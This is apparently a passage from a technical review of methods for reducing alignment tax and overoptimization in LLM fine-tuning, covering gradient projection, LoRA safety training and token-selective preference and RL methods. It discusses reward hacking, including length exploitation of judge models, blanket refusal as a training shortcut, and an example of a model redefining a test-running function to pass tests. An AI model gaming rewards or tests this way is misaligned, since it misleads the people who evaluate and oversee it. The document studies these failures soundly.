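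One experiment by Lu and colleagues comes close to testing overoptimization. They made DPO's KL constraint on the 7-billion-parameter model a hundred times weaker than usual. With AdamW, the MT-Bench score fell to 6.25, well below the starting model's, while a variant of the merging optimizer stayed above 6.9, roughly the starting score. They did not compare the two runs at equal KL divergence, so the merged run may simply have moved less from the starting model. They also did not count exploits. GPT-4 both ranked the preference pairs used in training and graded MT-Bench, so a model that learned to cater to GPT-4's preferences would have scored well on the benchmark too.

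### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

Averaging shrinks every change, including those that did no harm. Sun and colleagues' method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), tries to remove only the part of each update that affects general abilities.

Benchmark scores usually have no gradient, so Sun and colleagues substitute reference losses $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(i)}$. Each is an ordinary training loss on a small dataset for one ability. Their main experiments use two such datasets of 200 examples each, one with helpful answers to general requests and the other with correct answers to factual questions.

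Each reference loss has a gradient $g^{(i)}$ at the current weights. Together, the gradients span a subspace, which for two reference losses is a plane in a space with billions of dimensions. The Gram–Schmidt process turns them into perpendicular unit vectors:

$$u_1 = \frac{g^{(1)}}{\|g^{(1)}\|}, \qquad v_2 = g^{(2)} - \langle g^{(2)}, u_1\rangle u_1, \qquad u_2 = \frac{v_2}{\|v_2\|}.$$

The method drops $v_2$ if it is very short, because the second gradient then adds almost nothing new. The remaining vectors form the columns of $U$. The projection described earlier reduces the safety gradient $g$ to $\tilde g = g - U(U^\top g)$, and training moves the weights by $-\eta\tilde g$.

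This step is perpendicular to every reference gradient, so it leaves the reference losses unchanged to first order. It changes the safety loss by $-\eta\|\tilde g\|^2$, so the safety loss still falls unless the whole safety gradient lies in the reference subspace.

No other permitted direction does better than $-\tilde g$. Any direction $v$ that leaves the reference losses unchanged is perpendicular to the part of $g$ that the projection removed, so $\langle g, v\rangle = \langle \tilde g, v\rangle$. Among directions of a given length, this inner product is most negative when $v$ points opposite to $\tilde g$.

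### A projection by hand

Take a model with two weights and one reference loss, whose gradient is $(3, 4)$. The unit vector is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let the safety gradient be $g = (2, -4)$. Its component along $u$ is $2(0.6) - 4(0.8) = -2$, so

$$\tilde g = (2, -4) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4).$$

This is perpendicular to the reference gradient, since $3(3.2) - 4(2.4) = 0$.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the ordinary step is $(-0.2, 0.4)$. To first order, it lowers the safety loss by 2.0 and raises the reference loss by $-0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0$. The projected step, $(-0.32, 0.24)$, lowers the safety loss by 1.6, or 80% as much, and leaves the reference loss unchanged to first order.

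Projection removes overlap even when the overlap is useful. With a safety gradient of $(2, 4)$, an ordinary step would improve safety and lower the reference loss by 2.2, but projection would eliminate that reduction in loss.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only for small steps. Suppose the reference loss in the example curves upwards with a second derivative of 10 in every direction. The projected step has length 0.4, so it raises the reference loss by $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 \cdot 0.4^2 = 0.8$, almost as much as the first-order harm that the projection avoided. If the developer instead takes ten steps of a tenth of the size and recomputes the reference gradient before each one, the loss rises by at most 0.1 in total, assuming the safety gradient stays the same. If all ten steps use the original reference gradient, they follow the same straight line as the single step and again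 add 0.8.

Stale gradients make projection less effective. Sun and colleagues tested how often the subspace needs refreshing in DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered 3.33% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, before training and 1.57% after ordinary DPO. With projection, it scored 3.35% when they refreshed the subspace every five steps and 2.91% when they refreshed it every ten. When they never refreshed it, the model scored 1.50%, no better than with ordinary DPO.

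Adam's rescaling can also break the guarantee, which assumes a plain gradient step. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount. In the example, this step would go in the direction $(-1, 1)$, which raises the reference loss.

Projection is not guaranteed to preserve abilities missing from the reference data. With only the helpfulness examples as a reference, the SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.94%, compared with 3.17% when the reference contained only factual answers. However, reference data from another domain can still help. When Sun and colleagues used only school mathematics problems as the reference in supervised safety training, the SimpleQA score was 3.44%, compared with 0.79% without projection.

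Mathematics solutions contain few obscure facts, but like factual responses, they answer the question, whereas the safety data train the model to refuse. The projection may therefore be preserving a general tendency to answer questions, and the model may have retained the facts throughout.

### Scores for projection

Sun and colleagues trained two instruction-following models on 10,000 safety examples, first by supervised fine-tuning on refusals and then by DPO. In the DPO stage, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one was the most unsafe answer available. The table gives simple averages of the models' scores on four safety tests and on six tests of knowledge, instruction following, helpfulness and robustness, and the alignment tax is the fall in the six-test average.

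| Model and training | Safety average | General average | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 55.8 | 56.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 51.8 | 5.1 |
| LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 | 14.1 |
| Averaging with the starting weights | 77.6 | 54.5 | 2.4 |
| Projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 62.7 | 49.3 | – |
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 43.1 | 6.3 |
| LoRA | 80.1 | 32.8 | 16.6 |
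| Averaging with the starting weights | 72.7 | 48.2 | 1.1 |
| Projection | 80.0 | 47.9 | 1.4 |

Ordinary training, LoRA and projection finished within 1.5 points of one another in average safety on each model, although Sun and colleagues did not set out to match them. At nearly equal average safety, projection cut the tax by more than half. Results on individual safety tests differed more. The projected Llama model refused 45.8% of toxic requests from real conversations, compared with 59.4% after ordinary training, but its average stayed close because it refused more requests that involved stereotypes. On Qwen models, projection lowered the success rate of an attack that searches for text to break a model's refusals, from 32% to 26% with supervised training and from 54% to 24% with DPO.

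The paper's own summary measure, the average percentage change across all ten tests, is less informative. Projection raised it from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen, but 7.5 of those 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, where the fall from 3.33% to 0.53% without projection counts as an 84% loss. In raw score points, most of the benefit came from IFEval, a test of instruction following, where projection raised the score from 51.9 to 64.0.

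Sun and colleagues report no error bars, but their other experiments give a rough idea of the noise. When they estimated the subspace from 50, 100, 150 or 200 examples in DPO training, IFEval scores were 61.2, 64.3, 61.9 and 63.4. A difference of two or three points on that test could therefore easily be noise, but a difference of twelve is probably real.

LoRA's effect on the alignment tax was inconsistent. It tripled the tax for Qwen in two-stage training, but for Llama trained with DPO alone, it reduced the tax from 9.0 points to 2.8 at a similar level of safety. The learning rate was 100 times higher for LoRA than for ordinary training, which may have contributed to the large losses.

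The study did not measure reward hacking, but Sun and colleagues took one precaution against it. They gave right and wrong answers in the factual reference data the same format so that DPO could not separate them by format alone. A related idea, projection onto trusted directions, is aimed directly at reward hacking.

### Rank-one safety training

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, judged LoRA much more favourably. They studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Training a model to reason this way often makes it less safe, and safety training afterwards often makes it worse at reasoning. This loss of reasoning ability is a form of alignment tax known as the safety tax.

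They fine-tuned three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. Each refusal began with a one-line thought that the model should not answer. They trained either all the weights for five passes through the data or a LoRA correction for ten. They tested the model after every pass. Another model judged whether responses to harmful questions were safe. The reasoning tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming.

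Full finetuning made the models much safer but lowered their reasoning scores. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning scores close to those of the original models. With LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model lost a little on programming and the 8-billion-parameter model a little on mathematics, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on all the tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman plotted the safety and reasoning scores of every saved version, so their comparison accounts for differences in safety.

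They then looked for the smallest sufficient update in the 14-billion-parameter model. A rank-one update gave the best trade-off on the mathematics test and nearly the best on the science test. Applying LoRA to the attention layers as well as the feed-forward (MLP) blocks brought no clear benefit.

Each feed-forward block in this model has three weight matrices. Two of them, the up-projection and the gate, expand the internal state, and the down-projection compresses it. Training only the up-projection was often as good as training all three and was better on both programming tests. Training only the gate or only the down-projection was worse.

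The choice of layers mattered too. Corrections in only the middle 16 of the 48 layers did about as well as corrections in every layer on mathematics and science, and slightly worse on programming. Corrections in 16 early or 16 late layers gave a clearly worse trade-off. Because the three sets of layers are equally large, the number of trainable weights cannot explain this difference.

### Why a low rank could be enough

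Full finetuning of the 14-billion-parameter model produced updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. The stable rank, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman also call the intrinsic dimension, counts the directions in a matrix according to their strength:

$$\mathrm{intdim}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values. It is 1 if a single direction dominates and 10 if ten directions are equally strong. Earlier research had found that one or a few directions inside a model largely control whether it refuses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman therefore suspected that most of the changes in full finetuning were unnecessary for safety and disturbed reasoning.

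They support this with a theory of linear models that learn a base task and then a new one. The inputs for the new task contain a little noise along the directions that the base task uses. The correct outputs ignore this noise, so full finetuning eventually sets the base task's weights to zero and forgets the task entirely. A LoRA correction of rank $r$ can't do this to every direction at once. If the new task needs rank $r_{\mathrm{ft}}$ and $r$ is at least that large, the loss on the base task is at most about

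$$C\,\frac{r - r_{\mathrm{ft}}}{\mathrm{intdim}(\Theta_{\mathrm{base}})},$$

where $C$ is the loss of a model that always predicts zero and $\Theta_{\mathrm{base}}$ holds the base task's weights. The spare rank, $r - r_{\mathrm{ft}}$, does harm because training uses it to erase parts of the base task. If safety needs rank 1 and the developer chooses rank 5, the bound is about 3% of $C$ for a base task of intrinsic dimension 118.5, and about 26% for one of dimension 15.5.

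LoRA should therefore work well when the new behaviour is simple and the old ability is complex. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave safety training to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had no special reasoning training, and measured its performance on simpler language tasks. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. The theory is also consistent with the heavy losses in Sun and colleagues' two-stage LoRA runs, which also started from ordinary instruction-following models. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model was also much smaller than the reasoning models, and nobody measured the intrinsic dimension of reasoning or of instruction following directly.

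Another explanation is that models already have most of the behaviour that safety training is meant to produce. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* reports that reasoning models still contain the safety mechanisms of the models they came from, but that later training masks them. LoRA corrections in a few layers restored safe behaviour in four such models without lowering their reasoning performance. Reactivating an existing behaviour plausibly takes a smaller update than learning a new one.

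Restricting the direction of the LoRA update as well brought only modest gains. After training, Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the parts of the update that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. This lowered safety, so they scaled up the rest of the update. The resulting model did better than plain LoRA on mathematics and science, slightly better on one programming test and slightly worse on the other.

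### Full finetuning as a baseline

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for both methods, which may have put full finetuning at a disadvantage. That rate is 50 times the one Sun and colleagues used when they trained all the weights. Full finetuning at a lower rate might have reached the same safety with less damage to reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not try other learning rates or measure KL divergence, so their results do not separate the effect of low rank from that of a smaller change in behaviour.

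Some of the damage probably also reflects refusals of harmless requests rather than lost ability. An earlier evaluation had started every answer to a programming problem with a sentence announcing a working script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this opening because it effectively forced the fully finetuned model to write code when it would otherwise often refuse. They suspect that the opening explains the earlier evaluation's high scores for full finetuning, which would mean that the model could still program.

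### Refusal examples and exploitation

Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure reward hacking, and their method gave it little opportunity to arise. They chose supervised training, partly because it needs no reward model. The model imitates existing refusals and never tries out its own responses, so it cannot discover that a flawed response earns a high score. A rank-one update is enough to learn refusal, but this does not show whether such an update can learn an exploit in reinforcement learning.

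Refusing everything is the nearest equivalent to an exploit in this kind of training. If a dataset contains only harmful requests and refusals, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score. In Sun and colleagues' DPO data, too, one can nearly always tell which response is preferred from whether it is a refusal. A drop in general scores after such training could therefore come from forgetting or from a shortcut that the data allowed. A restriction that kept refusals from spreading to harmless requests would reduce the measured tax in both studies, even if it protected no knowledge.

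Counting refusals of harmless requests would help distinguish these explanations. XSTest, one of the safety tests Sun and colleagues used, was designed to detect exaggerated caution, but they ran only its unsafe prompts.

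## Training on selected tokens and its effect on overoptimization

A token mask excludes some tokens in each response from training but leaves every weight trainable, unlike weight masks, projections and LoRA, which restrict how the weights can change. The reason for using one is that a preference label or a verifier's score covers a whole response, often hundreds of tokens long, and many of those tokens would have been the same in a better or worse answer. Training on all of them may change the model's behaviour for no benefit, which might cause overoptimization sooner.

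### How methods choose tokens

Token-level methods differ mainly in where their information about each token comes from, as *GAW-PO* (2026) observes. An early method, SePO, gets it from a small model trained for the purpose. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, first had GPT-4 score individual tokens. In the preferred responses of an instruction-following dataset, about 36% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the total reward. To avoid needing GPT-4, SePO trains a small "oracle" model with DPO and scores each token by how much that training changed its probability:

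$$s(y_i) = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{oracle}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

DPO's implicit reward is a sum of such terms, so $s(y_i)$ is proportional to the contribution of token $y_i$. SePO keeps the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one. It then trains a larger policy on those tokens with a loss like SimPO's.

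With oracles of about 1 billion parameters, SePO beat DPO and SimPO by small margins for all five policies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests on which a judge model compares each answer with GPT-4's. The largest policy, with 13 billion parameters, won 15.5% of these comparisons when trained with SePO and 14.7% when trained with SimPO. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points.

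Yang and colleagues also claim that SePO reduces overoptimization. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on an older dataset with weaker responses. SePO raised its Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 13.6%, while four methods that use all tokens lowered it to between 9.5% and 11.7%. A simpler explanation for the lower win rates is that the preferred responses were worse than what the model already wrote, so training on them hurt it from the start. We cannot tell from final scores alone whether quality rose before it fell. SePO may have learned less from the poor data because it used fewer tokens.

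Poor token selection can make a model worse. When the oracle for the 13-billion-parameter model had seen less than about 70% of the preference data, the policy performed worse than it had before training. SePO had the best score in only 40% of comparisons in mathematics and coding, compared with 70% in writing and question answering. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because training on scattered tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning.

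Dong (2025) introduced Selective-DPO in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*. The method scores tokens by comparing the policy with the reference model that DPO already uses, so it needs no separate oracle. In a preferred response, a token's score is $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \log \pi_\theta$, which is high when the reference model assigns the token a higher probability than the policy does. In a rejected response, the sign is reversed. Training uses the 40% of tokens with the highest scores.

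Most of the improvement came from a better reference model. A 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 13.4% on Arena-Hard after ordinary DPO, 14.5% after Selective-DPO with a reference model of its own size, and 22.5% with a 10-billion-parameter reference model. Distillation from a model of that larger size, without token selection, reached 20.3%. With the large reference model, training on 80% of the tokens instead of 40% lowered the score to 19.3%, so selection probably contributed something. But DPO's penalty keeps the policy close to its reference model, so when the reference is a different, stronger model, the penalty pulls the policy towards that model and no longer preserves its original behaviour.

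### Uncertain tokens in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the best-known rule selects positions where the model is uncertain. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. In more than a million tokens of mathematical reasoning by Qwen3-8B, over half had an entropy below 0.01, while the top 20% were above 0.672. Words such as "however", "since" and "suppose" tended to have high entropy, and word endings and parts of formulas had low entropy. Wang and colleagues describe the uncertain tokens as forks, where the reasoning can go in different directions.

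They trained three base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. One version used every token, and the other used only the 20% of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy, setting the gradient to zero for the rest. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | All tokens | Top 20% only | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | +24% |
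| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | +61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | +37% |

The largest gain was on the 2025 problems of AIME, a difficult school competition, where the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. The model also did better on programming problems, although it had trained mostly on mathematics. Training only on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy worked much worse than training on all of them.

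These results show that a model can learn at least as much from a fifth of the tokens as from all of them. They are weak evidence about overoptimization, because the training reward and the benchmarks both check final answers and so don't measure any gap between the proxy and the quality of the reasoning. The comparison runs used the top 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens, the bottom 80%, or all of them, but none used a random 20% as a control.

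He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, explain why entropy is useful and why a cutoff is crude. Ideally, a token would get credit according to how much its probability changes once one knows whether the answer was right. On average, this change equals the mutual information between the next token and the reward, which can never exceed the entropy:

$$I(y_t;\, r \mid x, y_{<t}) \le H_t.$$

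If a model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is about 0.056 nats, so the choice between them can reveal very little about the reward on average. Higher entropy allows the choice to reveal more, but doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, a model may be quite unsure whether to write "thus" or "so" when the choice makes no difference to the answer.

Their method, HAPO, therefore adjusts the training signal gradually. It measures how far a token's entropy lies above or below the average for the group of responses, in standard deviations, and limits the result to obtain $C_t$. The new advantage is

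$$A_t' = A_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(A_t)\, C_t, \qquad |C_t| \le |A_t|/\varphi.$$

With the paper's settings, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\varphi = 2$, each token gets between 0.9 and 1.1 times its usual advantage. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.8 over six mathematics benchmarks with GRPO, 47.9 with the hard entropy mask and 48.6 with HAPO. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 53.9, 53.7 and 57.0, respectively.

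DAPO, which trains on every token, scored 47.2 on the larger model and 55.1 on the smaller one. The hard mask scored 0.7 points higher than DAPO on one model and 1.4 points lower on the other, so discarding 80% of the tokens did not reliably help. A 10% adjustment did at least as well as the hard mask.

### ConfPO's rule

ConfPO applies token selection to preference pairs and needs neither an oracle nor a reference model. Yoon and colleagues start from the size of each token's gradient,

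$$\|\nabla_\theta \log p_i\| = \frac{\|\nabla_\theta p_i\|}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $i$.

Improbable tokens tend to have large gradients because the probability is in the denominator. Measurements during training confirmed that the gradient shrank as the probability rose. A few tokens had very large gradients, and most had small ones.

The selection rule compares each token's probability with the average over its response:

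$$\tau(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}), \qquad S(y) = \{\, i : \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \le \tau(y) \,\}.$$

The loss is SimPO's, restricted to the selected tokens, with their number in place of the response length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ConfPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|S(y_w)|}\sum_{i \in S(y_w)} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,i} \mid x, y_{w,<i}) - \frac{\beta}{|S(y_l)|}\sum_{i \in S(y_l)} \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i}) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

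Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The preferred response is "The capital is Canberra." and the rejected one is "The capital is Sydney." The policy might give the tokens these probabilities:

| Response | The | capital | is | City | Full stop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Rejected | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

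In both responses, "The" and the name of the city have below-average probability, so ConfPO trains on those two tokens. Their average log-probability is −0.48 in the preferred response and −0.78 in the rejected one, a difference of 0.30. SimPO averages over all five tokens, which gives a difference of only 0.12.

The two losses differ less here than they might seem to, because "The capital is" begins both responses, and the upward and downward pushes on these words cancel even in SimPO. ConfPO drops the two full stops and raises the weight of each city name from one fifth to one half. Selection therefore strengthens the training signal for the remaining tokens, so a fair comparison has to tune the two methods separately. Yoon and colleagues tried 18 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for ConfPO, and it generally worked best with a smaller $\beta$ than SimPO, which partly offsets the extra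 weight. They trained SimPO with the settings from its original paper.

ConfPO selected about 40% of tokens at the start of training. By the end, the share had risen to 45% in Mistral-7B and 49% in Llama-3-8B, because the method recomputes the probabilities as the policy changes.

The choice of tokens mattered. As a control, Yoon and colleagues trained on the same share of tokens as ConfPO but picked them at random. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a strong reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. On Mistral-7B, this rate was 23.3% with random tokens, 27.1% with ordinary SimPO and 28.9% with ConfPO. On Llama-3-8B, the rates were 24.0%, 27.0% and 28.3%.

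Random selection may be especially harmful in a preference loss, which trains the model to raise the probability of tokens in the preferred response and lower it in the rejected one. If both responses contain the word "capital" but random selection keeps it in only one, the two effects no longer cancel, and training changes the probability of a word that has nothing to do with the preference. Random selection would therefore probably be easier to beat here than in reinforcement learning, where random token masks recovered much of full training's performance on held-out tests.

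### Longer answers on one model

ConfPO beat SimPO on all four models, but its margins differed between the two win rates. Each pair of numbers in the table gives SimPO first and ConfPO second.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 27.1, 28.9 | 23.4, 26.7 | 1,996, 2,021 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 37.0, 39.1 | 37.3, 38.4 | 2,023, 1,981 |
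| Llama-3-Base | 27.0, 28.3 | 25.7, 32.7 | 1,901, 2,885 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 48.8, 49.1 | 44.4, 45.0 | 1,795, 1,817 |

On Llama-3-Base, the raw win rate rose by 7.0 points but the length-controlled rate rose by only 1.3, and the responses became 52% longer. In the other three cases, length hardly changed and the two rates rose by more similar amounts. Most of the 7-point gain therefore most likely came from the judge's preference for longer answers. Some of the extra text may have been useful, since the length correction is a statistical estimate and can remove real improvements along with padding.

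A variant of ConfPO supports this reading. When Yoon and colleagues used the geometric mean of the probabilities as the threshold, the same model had a length-controlled rate of 28.1%, almost the same as with the usual threshold, but its raw rate was almost 4 points lower, at 28.8%.

If length explains the gain, ConfPO made a familiar kind of reward hacking worse on this model, or at least failed to prevent it. Length rose in only one of four cases, so the rule itself probably does not always favour long answers. The Arena-Hard results cannot settle the matter because the appendix appears to contain a copying error. It lists the same average length and the same confidence interval, 15.1% to 18.0%, for ConfPO on all four models, although the Llama-3-Base score was 23.8%, which is outside that interval.

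The length-controlled gains over SimPO range from 0.3 to 2.1 points, and the standard deviation of each win rate is about 1.6 points. The gains over DPO are larger, at 5.2 and 4.0 points on the two base models, but other researchers trained the DPO baselines.

### The overoptimization claim

Yoon and colleagues base their claim on a plot of win rate against KL divergence for Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Base. Each point is a model trained with either SimPO or ConfPO, using different hyperparameters. For both base models, the ConfPO curve lies above the SimPO curve.

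This is a fairer comparison than one at equal training steps. However, the plot includes no models trained on random tokens, so it does not show whether the choice of tokens produced the higher curve. The quality score also comes from a judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, the dataset on which both base models were trained. A policy that learned to exploit one of GPT-4's preferences, such as a preference for long answers, could rise on both measures.

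The explanation for the higher curve has three premises: the unselected tokens carry little information about preferences, training on them uses up KL divergence, and saving that KL keeps true quality higher.

An experiment by Yoon and colleagues directly supports the first premise. When they trained a model with SimPO on only the high-probability tokens, it learned the proxy task of ranking preferred responses above rejected ones by those tokens, but its win rate did not improve and sometimes fell. Training on only the low-probability tokens raised the win rate above that of ordinary SimPO.

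Experiments by He and colleagues support the same conclusion for reinforcement learning. When they trained only on the low-entropy tokens of correct answers, the model solved more training problems, but its outputs became much less varied. It needed 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on AIME problems as a model trained on the high-entropy tokens of correct answers. Still, SePO's weaker results in mathematics and coding suggest that predictable tokens can matter in some tasks.

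The second premise is doubtful, because confident predictions hardly move under training. Consider a choice between two tokens in which the model gives the sampled token a probability $p$, and let one number, the logit, determine $p$. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the logit is $1-p$, so a step of size $\eta$ moves the logit by $\eta(1-p)$. The resulting KL divergence is about

$$\tfrac12\, p(1-p)\,\big[\eta(1-p)\big]^2 = \tfrac12\,\eta^2\, p\,(1-p)^3.$$

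This is about $0.051\,\eta^2$ for $p = 0.30$ and $0.00006\,\eta^2$ for $p = 0.95$. A single step on the improbable token produces nearly 900 times as much KL, so leaving out the probable one barely reduces the total. The reduction could be larger over many steps, particularly in rejected responses, where training keeps lowering probabilities that start high. In reinforcement learning on all tokens, Wang and colleagues found that the entropy of predictable tokens changed very little over a whole run, which also suggests that these tokens account for little of the policy's movement.

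The third premise is wrong about what KL divergence measures. Quality falls when the policy moves towards responses that the proxy overrates, not simply because it moves away from the starting policy. The illustrative overoptimization curve used earlier has a peak gain of 1.79 at a KL of 20. If half of SimPO's KL goes into harmless changes and ConfPO avoids these completely, SimPO reaches this peak at a KL of 40 and ConfPO at 20.

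| KL divergence | Gain with SimPO | Gain with ConfPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 1.71 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 1.79 | 1.66 |
| 64 | 1.74 | 1.35 |

ConfPO looks better at first and worse later, but both methods have the same best result. Saving KL would therefore make the decline begin at a smaller KL, not prevent it. The ConfPO curve would have a higher peak only if training on the unselected tokens harmed the model, as the experiment with high-probability tokens suggests it sometimes does. Avoiding that harm would be a real reduction in overoptimization. The best evidence of such a reduction is the small difference in length-controlled win rates, 1.8 points on Mistral-Base and 1.3 on Llama-3-Base. Yoon and colleagues say in their appendix that ConfPO's effect on overoptimization needs further investigation.

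They did not test abilities the model had before this training. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how well a model answers requests, which the training was meant to improve, so the study provides no evidence about the alignment tax. Yang and colleagues came closer by reporting mathematics and coding scores separately. SePO raised the 13-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 3.15 to 3.55 out of 10 and its coding score from 3.30 to 3.95. With DPO, the mathematics score was higher, at 4.10. Neither ability declined under SePO, but the benchmark has only 80 questions across eight categories.

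### Why a token mask does not confine the change

Even if training ignores a token completely, the token's probability can change, because the model computes all its predictions with the same weights. A model with one weight $w$ and two binary choices is enough to show this. Let the probabilities of the first option in each choice be

$$p_1 = \sigma(w), \qquad p_2 = \sigma(0.8\,w),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in the preference losses. At $w = 0$ both are 0.50. Training uses only the first choice and raises $w$ to 1. The trained probability rises to 0.73, and the untrained one rises to 0.69.

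The KL divergence of a binary choice with probability $p$ from an even choice is

$$D(p) = p\log(2p) + (1-p)\log\big(2(1-p)\big).$$

This gives 0.111 for the trained choice and 0.074 for the untrained one, a total of 0.185. Masking half the tokens removes half of the training signal, but the untrained, masked tokens still account for 40% of the change in behaviour.

The size of this effect depends on how strongly the choices are linked. If the second probability did not depend on $w$, the mask would confine the change completely. Replacing $0.8$ with $-0.8$ would make the untrained probability fall to 0.31. In a real model with billions of weights, most pairs of tokens are probably linked much more weakly, but a response has many tokens and the links extend to other prompts.

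A mask can also remove a training signal that would have limited a probability's rise. Suppose the first option of choice 1 is a token in a preferred response and the first option of choice 2 is a token in a rejected response, with equal coefficients. At $w = 0$, the preferred token raises $w$ by 0.5 per unit of step size and the rejected token lowers it by 0.4, so ordinary training raises $w$ by 0.1. If a mask drops the rejected token, $w$ rises by 0.5, and the probability of the rejected token rises five times as fast as with ordinary training.

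*GAW-PO* measures this kind of link. It scores each rejected token by the inner product between its gradient and the gradients of preferred responses, both from the same pair and averaged over the dataset. In the example, the gradients are 0.4 and 0.5, so their inner product is 0.2. A positive value means that making the rejected token less likely also makes the preferred response less likely. ConfPO uses the token's own probability, which doesn't measure these side effects.

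Keeping the probabilities of unselected tokens from changing would require a penalty, such as a KL penalty at those positions. SePO, ConfPO and the high-entropy mask do not include one. Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty, and their models' responses were 24% to 61% longer than those of models trained on all tokens. Training fewer tokens with the mask did not keep the model's overall behaviour closer to that of ordinary training.

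### Finer credit and the tokens that carry an exploit

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, give a theoretical reason to expect less reward hacking when training distinguishes between parts of a response. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model gives the whole response one score $R(y)$, and each token's advantage is roughly $R(y) - V_t$, where $V_t$ estimates the reward expected at that point. If these estimates are small compared with the reward, every token's advantage has the same sign, so one update reinforces everything in a high-scoring response. Chen and colleagues argue that a few patterns that strongly influence the reward model can dominate such updates, which raises the risk of hacking.

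The argument is right that coarse credit adds noise, but it does not follow that finer credit would reduce hacking. Over many responses, words that have no effect on the reward appear in both good and bad samples, so their effects on training tend to cancel out. The remaining updates push the model towards whatever raises the reward, including any exploit. Finer credit makes these updates less noisy, which could help the model learn the exploit sooner.

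Chen and colleagues' own method illustrates the danger. It deletes single words from each sentence and measures how the reward model's score changes. Sentences where deletions change the score more tend to receive a larger share of the reward, which a small network then divides among their tokens. If the reward model overrates an authoritative phrase, deletions in that sentence will change the score a lot, so the method will tend to give the sentence more credit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that redistributing the reward "cannot correct reward-model misspecification".

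They did not measure hacking, but their measurements of KL divergence are relevant. They trained Gemma-2-9B with the same reward model and four ways of assigning credit. Late in training, the average KL divergence was 0.0052 with uniform credit, 0.0062 with credit by sentence, 0.0084 with their full method and 0.0090 with credit by token alone. The reward that training maximized was also higher with the finer methods than with uniform credit. Finer credit therefore led to more movement and more proxy reward, whereas ConfPO's explanation assumes that concentrating on important tokens saves KL. (The S2T methods keep training on every token and only change the weights, so the two results don't contradict each other directly.)

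In an example run at a higher learning rate, two other token-level methods became unstable, with KL divergence rising steadily while the training reward fell below zero. This was a training failure rather than reward hacking, which would have raised the proxy reward. Sentence-level credit was more stable than token-level credit in several such tests. A separate reward model rated the full method's responses higher than those of ordinary RLHF in 51.1% of comparisons and lower in 39.5%.

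Training only on selected tokens could make reward hacking easier if the exploit depends on a few of those tokens. In a programming task, a single uncertain token may commit the model to redefining the function that runs the tests, after which the rest of the fake function is predictable. A method that trains only on uncertain tokens skips the predictable ones but still reinforces the one that led to the hack, because the hack receives the same reward as before.

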